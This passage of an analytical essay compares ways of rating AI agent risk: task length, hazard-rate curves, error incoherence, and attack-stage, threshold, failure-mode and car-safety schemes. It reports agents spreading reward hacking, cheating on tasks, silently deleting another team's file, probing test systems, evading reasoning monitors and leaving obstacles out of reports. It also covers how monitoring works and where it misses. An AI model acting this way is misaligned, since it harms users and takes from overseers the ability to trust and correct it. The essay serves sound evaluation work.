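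The argument works only if n rises with human time and p stays about the same from one action to the next. Accidents also have to be independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely.

### How many actions a task takes

Agents take more actions on tasks that take people longer. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the benchmark of desktop jobs, agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour and on none that take over two hours. Between these two groups, the share of tasks averaging 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% to 42.9%.

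The number of actions an agent takes seems to grow more slowly than the time a person needs for the same task. The median task takes people about 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld, but Claude Opus 4.7 took only about ten times as many steps (318 compared with 30). If that pattern holds, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about four times as many actions. The true increase may be larger, because the benchmark stopped every run at 500 steps.

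The number of chances to do harm also depends on the agent. When agents could make several tool calls in one step, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 597 calls per task and GPT-5.5 made about 150 on the same 108 tasks. If one call in 10,000 caused harm, Opus would have a 5.8% chance of causing harm on each task and GPT-5.5 would have a 1.5% chance.

Agents often need far fewer actions than people do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired professionals with four agent systems on the same 16 work tasks. People averaged 981 steps and agents averaged 34. Part of the gap comes from the recording method, which might count a short typed phrase as one step for a person and a whole file as one step for an agent. But the agents also wrote programs for almost everything, even design work that people did by clicking and dragging.

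Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less risk, because one action can do more. A person renaming a thousand files by hand will probably notice if the first few names look wrong, but an agent's script can misname all thousand in one action.

Most actions can't do lasting harm. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Claude judged in Anthropic's data, a job of 5,000 actions contains 40 irreversible ones. An average p of 0.01% across all 5,000 would mean a 1.25% chance of harm at each of the 40 and none at the rest. The forty-hour rainfall job has no dangerous actions, so its risk stays at zero however many steps the agent takes. Hours predict accidents only if dangerous actions increase with the total number of actions, and they may not, since a website that takes four weeks to build instead of two still goes live only once.

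### Half-lives and falling failure rates

The assumption that p stays constant resembles one that researchers have debated about task failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

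This simple model fitted the data from Kwa and colleagues about as well as METR's own curve. Ord suggested that it fits because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task because agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts new evidence from METR's data for a more flexible curve:

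S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and s stretches or shrinks the curve. If the shape parameter k is 1, the failure rate stays constant as the task goes on. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate (k = 1) | Success with a falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
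|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

If the failure rate falls during a task, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. An agent with a two-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about six seconds, compared with about 100 seconds under the half-life model.

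If accidents followed the same kind of curve, the risk estimated by the counting argument would depend heavily on k. Suppose a job of 50 actions has a 0.5% chance of an accident whatever the value of k. A job of 5,000 actions would then have a 39% chance when k is 1, about 8% when k is 0.6, and 99% when k is 1.5.

### Why METR's curves can't show what happens during a task

The apparent fall in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a constant half-life of ten hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones, it will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks. Assuming a single constant failure rate, we would then predict success on fewer than 4% of ten-hour tasks, but the agent will succeed on 25%, nearly all of them easy. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable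 as it works.

Ord warned about this effect in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves the stronger result that neither METR's curve nor the newer one can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely evaluators measure them.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, and for several leading models in METR's data they suggest a rising rate. But this interpretation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task.

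The paper tests this assumption with chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplies its last result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The author gave 100 such chains to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran each one eight times at each length. When the model had to do 24 steps, it got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When it had to do 48, it got the same first 24 steps right in only 573.

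In three more experiments, one on a different model, extra length also made the early steps less reliable. The largest cause was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the author supplied the correct 24th result and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the error rate fell to about that of a short task.

This is a reason to split up long jobs. Splitting gains nothing under the simple formula, which uses the same p for long and short jobs. But it may help if a long job makes each step less reliable and somebody can check the result at each break. The arithmetic experiments involved no tools or real work, so they don't show how much a company would gain.

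### Failing a task and doing harm

These models all describe task failure rather than harm. An agent can fail a task only once, but it can do harm repeatedly while working on it. So even if agents become less likely to fail as they work, they won't necessarily become less likely to do harm.

Sometimes the danger grows because of what the agent has already done. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* run, an agent working on an audio project noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space were left. It downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files anyway and used up the remaining space, which could have crashed the system. The same download would have been harmless on an emptier disk. The danger may also fall, for example when an agent learns early which database is live and avoids it afterward.

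### Accidents that come together

Real accidents are often not independent. Suppose one job in 10,000 begins with the agent mistaking the live database for the test one, and every action it then takes does damage. In all other jobs, the agent does no damage. The average chance of harm per action is 0.01%, as in the original example, but the chance of any accident is now 0.01% for both the 50-action job and the 5,000-action job, instead of 0.5% and 39%.

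The longer job is still more dangerous, because the confused agent takes 5,000 harmful actions instead of 50. The expected number of harmful actions is the same as with independent accidents, but they all happen in one rare disaster. Someone who notices the damage early and stops the agent can prevent most of them, so fast detection helps much more here than against isolated slips.

One agent's bad behavior can also make others more likely to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automatic check. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and the cheat had been accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared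 with 2% of the others.

Cheating isn't always harmful, but if harmful shortcuts spread the same way, p would rise once teammates saw one. Such shortcuts would have more time to spread in a month-long project with many agents than in an afternoon's work. The number of agents and whether they can see each other's work probably matter at least as much as the project's length.

### Random errors and systematic ones

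An agent may make a mistake once and never again, or it may make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error was of each kind. They generally had a model attempt each question at least 30 times, and then split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error. A model that picks the same wrong answer on all 30 attempts has bias but no variance. Variance is the part that comes from inconsistency, such as picking a different answer on each attempt. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

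The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of open models on science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this, and the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally successful.

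This doesn't show that longer work causes more accidents. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused. Incoherence is also the random part's share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls. If the systematic part drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and the random part stays at 0.10, incoherence rises from 50% to 83%, while total error falls from 0.20 to 0.12. And the study measured how long the models worked, not how long a person would need.

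The results matter more for how evaluators look for accidents. If an agent made the same harmful mistake every time, a single test run would reveal it. If an accident happened at random in 0.5% of runs, evaluators would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and that many runs would be most expensive for long tasks.

Random errors are also hard to correct in real work. Hägele and colleagues reduced variance by averaging a model's answers over many attempts, but they point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't reset everything and try again. They expect failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they studied tasks with well-specified goals, and warn that systematic errors could dominate when developers train a model toward a goal they didn't intend.

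### Losing track of instructions

Long runs give an agent more time to forget what its user told it. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* job, an agent had to process purchase orders while new messages in a team chat changed the rules. One message replaced an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later correction changed the budget and the choice of vendor. The agents often treated the messages as irrelevant. GPT-5.5 also edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the protected row but missed a colleague's approval.

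The benchmark's developers trace some of these failures to memory. Agents often keep the details of a task only in their own compressed reasoning, so information from early in a run can disappear hundreds of steps later. A safety instruction, such as a warning to leave the live database alone, could presumably disappear too, so each action could plausibly become more dangerous as a task gets longer. However, this evidence comes from reading individual runs and doesn't show how fast the danger grows.

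Researchers could test whether agents become less obedient as they work by adapting a method from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026). The method follows each agent for up to 20 steps and records when the agent first makes a claim that ends the run. It estimates the chance of such a claim separately for each step, so it doesn't assume a constant rate. A study of drift could record the first broken instruction instead. However, many real runs last far longer than 20 steps.

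### Different agents on the same tasks

Even if length increases the risk, it may matter much less than the choice of model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

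A scenario's human completion time is the same whichever model attempts it, so it explains none of this 78-fold difference. Under the repeated-chances formula, raising a risk from 0.8% to 62.8% would take about 120 times as many actions. If the number of actions rose in proportion to human completion time, a 20-minute task would have to grow to a full working week to produce that increase.

Some of the cheating, such as tampering with a scoring program, might harm nothing except the test. Other cases would cause real damage. In one, the agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan averages its rates over all the scenarios, so they don't show whether agents cheat more on the longer ones.

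Instructions can also greatly affect how often agents cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although stricter wording made four models cheat more. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the test's own computer systems.

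## Other ways of classifying tasks in safety evaluations

Evaluators can also sort tasks by the part each one plays in an attack, by the harm a successful agent would make possible, or by what each single action does. Engineers have rated hazards in factories and cars for decades without timing anyone. These methods disagree about which tasks are dangerous, as four examples show:

- An agent already logged in to a company's server deletes the live database, which has no backup.
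- A criminal has an agent build a phishing site, with a plausible domain, a login page and an email that leads people to it.
- An agent looks for duplicate payments in a read-only copy of a company's accounts, which would take a person about a week. Accountants then decide which suppliers to ask for refunds.
- A criminal has an agent find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet, which would take a person about a month.

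### Tiers of human time

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff et al., 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, sorts tasks into five tiers by how long they take a human: under a minute, up to an hour, up to a day, up to a week, and longer. It uses human time because this puts very different agents on one scale. The lowest tier includes a coding agent tidying the layout of a block of code and a humanoid robot picking up a dropped object. The highest includes writing a complete software application and helping on a building site for several weeks.

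An agent reaches a tier only if it also does well on all the tiers below it. METR's hypothetical agent that finished 20% of month-long tasks but failed 30% of ten-minute ones would therefore get little credit for the long tasks. D'Oro and colleagues count only the time a person spends working, so a two-day wait for a cloud provider's approval isn't counted.

Human time has an advantage over most other ratings because an hour is a fixed unit, whereas nobody can say whether a "Critical" risk is twice a "High" one. This lets evaluators compare models from different companies, calculate how fast time horizons double and forecast when they will reach a given length. METR explained in its 2024 protocol that it could simply have reported the percentage of tasks an agent completed if it had known that the tasks were evenly spread by the level of dangerous ability they required. Because it didn't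 know that, it spread them by hours instead.

D'Oro and colleagues rate safety using separate tiers for misuse by the user, misbehavior by the agent, and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. They don't use human completion time for these ratings.

### Stages of an attack and milestones

An evaluator can classify tasks by the stage of a cyberattack they belong to and test how much an agent helps with each one. In a well-known model from the defense company Lockheed Martin, attackers study the target, prepare a weapon, deliver it, exploit a flaw, install their software, take remote control, and carry out their goal, such as stealing or destroying data.

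For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They identified seven typical chains of attack and looked for the stages where AI could cut attackers' costs most. They then wrote 50 challenges covering different stages.

The work an agent saves an attacker matters because the agent can make an attack much easier without being able to complete it. Suppose an attack takes a person 100 hours, 90 of them spent writing the malicious program. An agent that can write the program but can't deliver it would score zero on the whole attack, but would still save the attacker 90 hours.

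Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.0 models on tasks that an AI system might have to do to spread by itself, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a language model on a new server. It similarly divided tasks into milestones, so that evaluators could measure how close an agent came to completing a task it failed. AISI's cyber ranges give partial credit for the same reason.

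Phuong and colleagues also estimated how many bits of information an expert would have to supply to get the agent through a task. Picking the best of eight actions that the agent suggests supplies three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), so an agent that needs four such choices needs 12 bits of help. This measure reflects the risk from a criminal who steps in whenever the agent gets stuck better than a time horizon does. But it doesn't measure how hard the information was to get, so a stolen password counts as the same number of bits whether the thief took a minute or a year to find it.

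Milestones cover resource acquisition well, since a milestone can be a password, a paid account or control of another machine. They provide much less information about irreversibility. Counting milestones also gives the same credit for opening an email account as for taking over the last server in a network.

Evaluators can only set milestones for routes to harm they have thought of. A test organized around attacks would probably not cover an agent that accidentally deletes customer records while cleaning up a test system, because no attacker is involved.

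### Thresholds for harm and for replacing people

The main developers currently define their thresholds by what a model could help someone do, or whose work it could take over. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' policies, describes such thresholds as capability levels that would pose severe risk and require strong new protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

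OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. In September 2026, OpenAI restated the two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

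The self-improvement thresholds compare the model with OpenAI's staff. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The time in this threshold is how long the company takes to make progress, not how long a person takes to do a task.

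Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, one level was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Anthropic's threshold, described earlier, is also about replacing research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

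Anthropic once tied its capability levels more tightly to safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy listed the protections each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

These thresholds track danger more closely than human completion time does. Learning to find duplicate payments brings an agent no closer to any of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, however long the job takes a person. But the thresholds classify models, and a task only provides evidence about a model. They also mostly cover harm a model could do by succeeding at a task, so a model below every threshold could still delete a live database by mistake.

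OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements, comes closer to covering resource acquisition and detectability. Its loss-of-control tiers depend partly on whether a model can plant flaws that survive expert review, avoid detection, and gain resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The tiers concern models that hide what they are doing, so an unintended mistake that nobody notices wouldn't raise a model's tier.

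### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it meets five criteria.

- Plausible: someone can describe how AI would cause the harm. This is easy for the deletion.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm. An evaluator could count deletions in a copy of the system.
- Severe: the harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One company's database falls far short.
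- Net new: nobody could have done this, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021. An engineer could have deleted the database then.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a workable way to remedy it.

The deletion easily meets the last criterion, but OpenAI wouldn't track it because it fails two others. The last criterion can't be used by itself to classify everyday tasks, since a typing error can be instantaneous and so meet it.

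The criterion is also broader than irreversibility. A harm needs to meet only one of its conditions, so an attack that shuts off a country's electricity for a day could qualify even if engineers restore everything. A harm that builds up slowly and has a remedy would not qualify. For example, doctors can correct a slightly low dose of blood thinner, but they may never notice that it is wrong. A harm can therefore fail to meet the criterion and still be irreversible in practice because nobody detects it in time.

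The criterion still seems to be in force, although OpenAI plans to change the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that builds on it. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement didn't withdraw any of the five criteria, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, from November 17, 2026, still has a section on tracked categories.

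OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower bar for severity. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, regardless of how fast the harm happens or whether anyone can remedy it.

### Profiles of the agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate the agent on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its simulated or physical surroundings. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal it can break into parts and pursue. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. A self-driving taxi, for example, has high autonomy and efficacy but low generality.

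Human completion time is most closely related to goal complexity. Efficacy is a better indicator of danger because it differs between an agent confined to a test environment and the same agent with access to a live database.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user:

1. The operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
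2. The collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
3. The consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. The approver is asked only about difficult or risky steps.
5. The observer watches and can stop the agent.

Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy level as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability, so a company can run a very capable agent at a low level. Moving the user from observer to approver could prevent the database deletion if the agent asks before it runs the command and the approver realizes that the database is live.

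The level doesn't indicate whether the approver will notice a mistake, or how bad the mistake would be. The level may also change after release. Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than beginners to let it act without approval, so a product built for approvers may have many observers.

Profiles can't rank tasks that the same agent does under the same supervision, so cleaning payment data and attacking a network would get the same rating. Their main use is to decide, before an agent gets a task, how much freedom it should have.

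### Risk scores for single actions

Scoring actions one by one, as Anthropic did with its million tool calls, can reveal a dangerous step inside an otherwise harmless task. An evaluator then has to combine the scores to rate the whole task.

Suppose the network attack takes 5,000 actions, of which ten score 10 out of 10 for risk and the rest score 2. The average is about 2.0. The deletion is a single action with a score of 9, so it looks more than four times as risky. If the evaluator uses the highest score instead, the attack scores higher, 10 to 9. The highest score is usually the better measure of danger, but it is the same for one destructive action as for a hundred equally destructive ones.

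Neither method works well when the harm comes from a combination of actions. A programmer can write a worm in hundreds of small edits, each of which looks like ordinary code. A judge that sees one edit at a time might give each one a low score.

OpenAI now runs a version of this while its agents work. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions and the available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the problem is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

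Responding within an hour may be soon enough to stop a month-long network attack, but the database deletion takes only ten seconds. For an action that fast, a score helps only if the system uses it to block the command before it runs.

Whether a model is monitored can also depend on how capable its developer thinks it is. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for training and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as its Sol models. Because this rule still depends on a judgment of overall capability, underestimating a model can still leave all of its actions unmonitored.

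### Severity, occurrence and detection

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team of engineers lists the ways in which a part or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection (D) is how poorly the existing checks would catch the problem, so 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. The traditional method multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

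RPN = S × O × D

Detection here is narrower than detectability as defined at the start, because it covers only catching a fault before it reaches the customer. If no check stands between the agent and a command that deletes a live database, D should be close to 10, even though everyone would notice the deletion afterwards.

Only this method scores detection separately. Teams have to count irreversibility as part of severity, and the method covers resource acquisition only if they list it as a failure mode.

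The weak part is the multiplication, because the ratings are ordinal. They put failures in order without fixing the distance between them, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The engineers could replace the numbers with others in the same order without changing what they mean, but this can change how the products of the ratings rank.

Suppose a team rates failures only by severity and occurrence, with three levels each. Failure X has severity 3 and occurrence 1, while failure Y has 2 for both. Y looks worse because its product is 4 and X's is 3. If the team numbers the levels 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the order of the levels is the same, but X now looks worse because its product is 5 and Y's is still 4.

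Very different risks can also get the same number. A deadly failure that is rare and easy to catch (10 × 2 × 2) scores 40, and so does a trivial one that is more frequent and harder to catch (2 × 4 × 5). Partly for such reasons, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the multiplication in 2019 with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority and puts the most weight on severity.

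### Severity, exposure and controllability

The car safety standard ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and these ratings carry over well to agents. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E1 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

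A table in the standard converts the ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. The result is the same as adding the three numbers, where a total of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. Many of the steps between ratings stand for roughly tenfold differences. E3, for example, covers situations that take up 1% to 10% of driving time, and E4 covers anything above 10%. Adding the ratings is therefore a little like multiplying the probabilities behind them. Without steps like these, adding ordinal numbers can be as arbitrary as multiplying them.

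For an agent, exposure could be the share of its working time when it can delete live data. Controllability could be the chance that a person or a safeguard prevents the loss after the agent makes a mistake. Severity would have to include financial damage, since the car standard counts only injuries.

An agent that always has full access to a live database with no backup would then get S3, E4 and C3, which is level D. If the owner adds a tested backup and a 48-hour delay on deletions, C3 might become C1, which would lower the level to B. If the owner also limits the agent's access to the live database to less than 1% of its working time, E4 becomes E2 and the total of 6 is below level A, although the deletion takes ten seconds in all three cases.

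The ratings don't include how often the component fails. In a car, the safety level determines how reliable the component has to be, and engineers test for that separately. An owner could likewise work out how reliable an agent must be to work on the live database, then test whether it is. The approach is weakest for misuse, because a criminal who controls an agent wants the attack to succeed, whereas a driver tries to avoid a crash. Controllability would then have to depend on the victims and on whoever monitors the agent.

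### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and draws on several of these methods.

Companies that sign the Code must set measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. These tiers are similar to the company thresholds, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary for the Code. A company could also define a tier in human hours, as long as it explained why that tier was appropriate for the risk.

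Companies must estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, which are two of the three ratings in failure mode analysis. They may use a score, a matrix or a probability. OpenAI reports that it makes such estimates for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

The Code also lists features that can make a risk systemic, including harm that happens fast and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. These resemble the two halves of OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, but the Code doesn't require a risk to have either. Its sources of risk include a model's ability to act autonomously, its access to tools and the amount of human oversight, which are close to what agent profiles describe. The Code doesn't require companies to score single actions or measure how long tasks take people.

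### The four tasks compared

The scores for single actions, failure mode analysis and car safety in this table are illustrative. In the attack-stage row, tasks rank higher if they cover more of an attack or come closer to the final damage. The cyber-tier row uses OpenAI's 2026 tiers.

| Method | Deleting a live database | Building a phishing site | A week of payment-data cleaning | A month-long network attack |
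|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Under a minute (4th) | An hour to a day (3rd) | A day to a week (2nd) | Over a week (1st) |
| Stage of an attack | Final stage (2nd) | Early stage (3rd) | None (4th) | All stages (1st) |
| Company cyber tier | None (joint 3rd) | Tier 1 (2nd) | None (joint 3rd) | Tier 2 (1st) |
| Agent profile | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all |
| Riskiest single action, out of 10 | 9 (2nd) | 6 (3rd) | 2 (4th) | 10 (1st) |
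| Failure mode analysis (S × O × D) | 8 × 2 × 9 = 144 (3rd) | 6 × 7 × 5 = 210 (2nd) | 4 × 7 × 8 = 224 (1st) | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 (4th) |
| Car safety (S + E + C) | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D (1st) | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, level A (3rd) | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, no level (4th) | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, level B (2nd) |

Human time and most of the other methods rank the network attack first. But human time also ranks payment-data cleaning above phishing and the deletion, and only failure mode analysis does the same. An evaluator who checked only the network attack could therefore overestimate how well human time works. Human time ranks the deletion last, while the car-safety ratings rank it first because the agent always has access and nobody can step in after the command.

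The company tiers miss the database deletion for a different reason. They measure how much a model adds to what attackers can do, and an attacker who is already logged in can delete a database without a model.

Failure mode analysis gives the strangest result because it ranks the botnet attack below bookkeeping. Bookkeeping comes first because small errors are frequent and hard to spot, even though accountants can correct them. The botnet attack comes last because a weak agent will rarely manage it. If a better model raised the attack's occurrence score from 2 to 5, the product of its scores would be 250, moving it from last place to first.

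Small disagreements between raters can also change the ranking. If one engineer rated the deletion's occurrence as 3 instead of 2, its product would rise to 216 and exceed the phishing site's. An experienced team would probably see the problem and look at severity first, but the ranking would then depend on the team's judgment instead of the formula.

### Agreement between raters

Two people are more likely to agree on how long a task takes a human than on how dangerous it is. Times from METR's timers differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the sixtyfold range of a tier that runs from a minute to an hour. Agreement is harder on very long tasks because most of their human times are estimates.

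Raters can agree even more easily on whether an agent has reached a milestone once someone has written the milestones down, because they can check facts such as whether the agent has the password. Experts may still disagree about which milestones matter. Raters should also find it fairly easy to agree on the user's role in Feng and colleagues' levels, since they can check when the product stops for approval.

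Action scores are less consistent, as the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility labels suggest. Company thresholds contain words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel", which leave room for argument. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that outside experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed one of OpenAI's internal red lines. OpenAI had rated its models up to then as High for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, its next model.

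When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it "cannot rule out" that it has. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a Critical rating can indicate either that a model has a dangerous ability or that nobody has shown that it lacks one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that OpenAI's newest models deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident that they didn't.

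### Cost

An agent profile is the rating that takes the least work to produce, because an evaluator can get most of it from the product's design and permissions. Engineering ratings take a few hours of meetings if the people attending know the system.

Measuring how long a task takes humans requires much more work than guessing. A single month-long task could take more than a hundred hours of skilled work for each person who tries it. Testing realistic stages of an attack also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to build a network to attack.

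Company thresholds take only a few sentences to write, but OpenAI needs automated tests, expert attacks on the model and sometimes outside evaluations to decide whether a model has reached one. Scoring actions continuously adds overhead, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring an agent that costs $10 an hour to run would add about $2 an hour, whether its tasks are harmless or dangerous.

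### What happens as models improve

Milestones and thresholds stop being informative once models pass them. According to ratings quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, but only Astra High for self-improvement. Critical is the top level, so the framework can't show whether the next model is more dangerous in cybersecurity than these two.

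Thresholds also give little warning. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of seeing the latest test results. A trend in human hours can show that a limit is a year or six months away, though forecasts based on such trends have often underestimated the pace of progress. Evaluators can extend the scale by adding longer tasks, but each extension costs more than the last.

Action scores stay useful as agents improve, because deleting a live database does as much damage whether the agent is strong or weak. But the scores may become less reliable if agents learn to mislead whoever assigns them. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and both new models more often leave known obstacles out of their reports.

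For accidents, the car-safety ratings need the least revision as models change, because they depend on what the agent can reach and who can stop it. A new model changes a rating only if the owner gives it more access or removes a safeguard. However, nobody can assign the ratings in a laboratory, because a developer who tests a model before release doesn't know which databases customers will connect it to or whether those customers keep backups.
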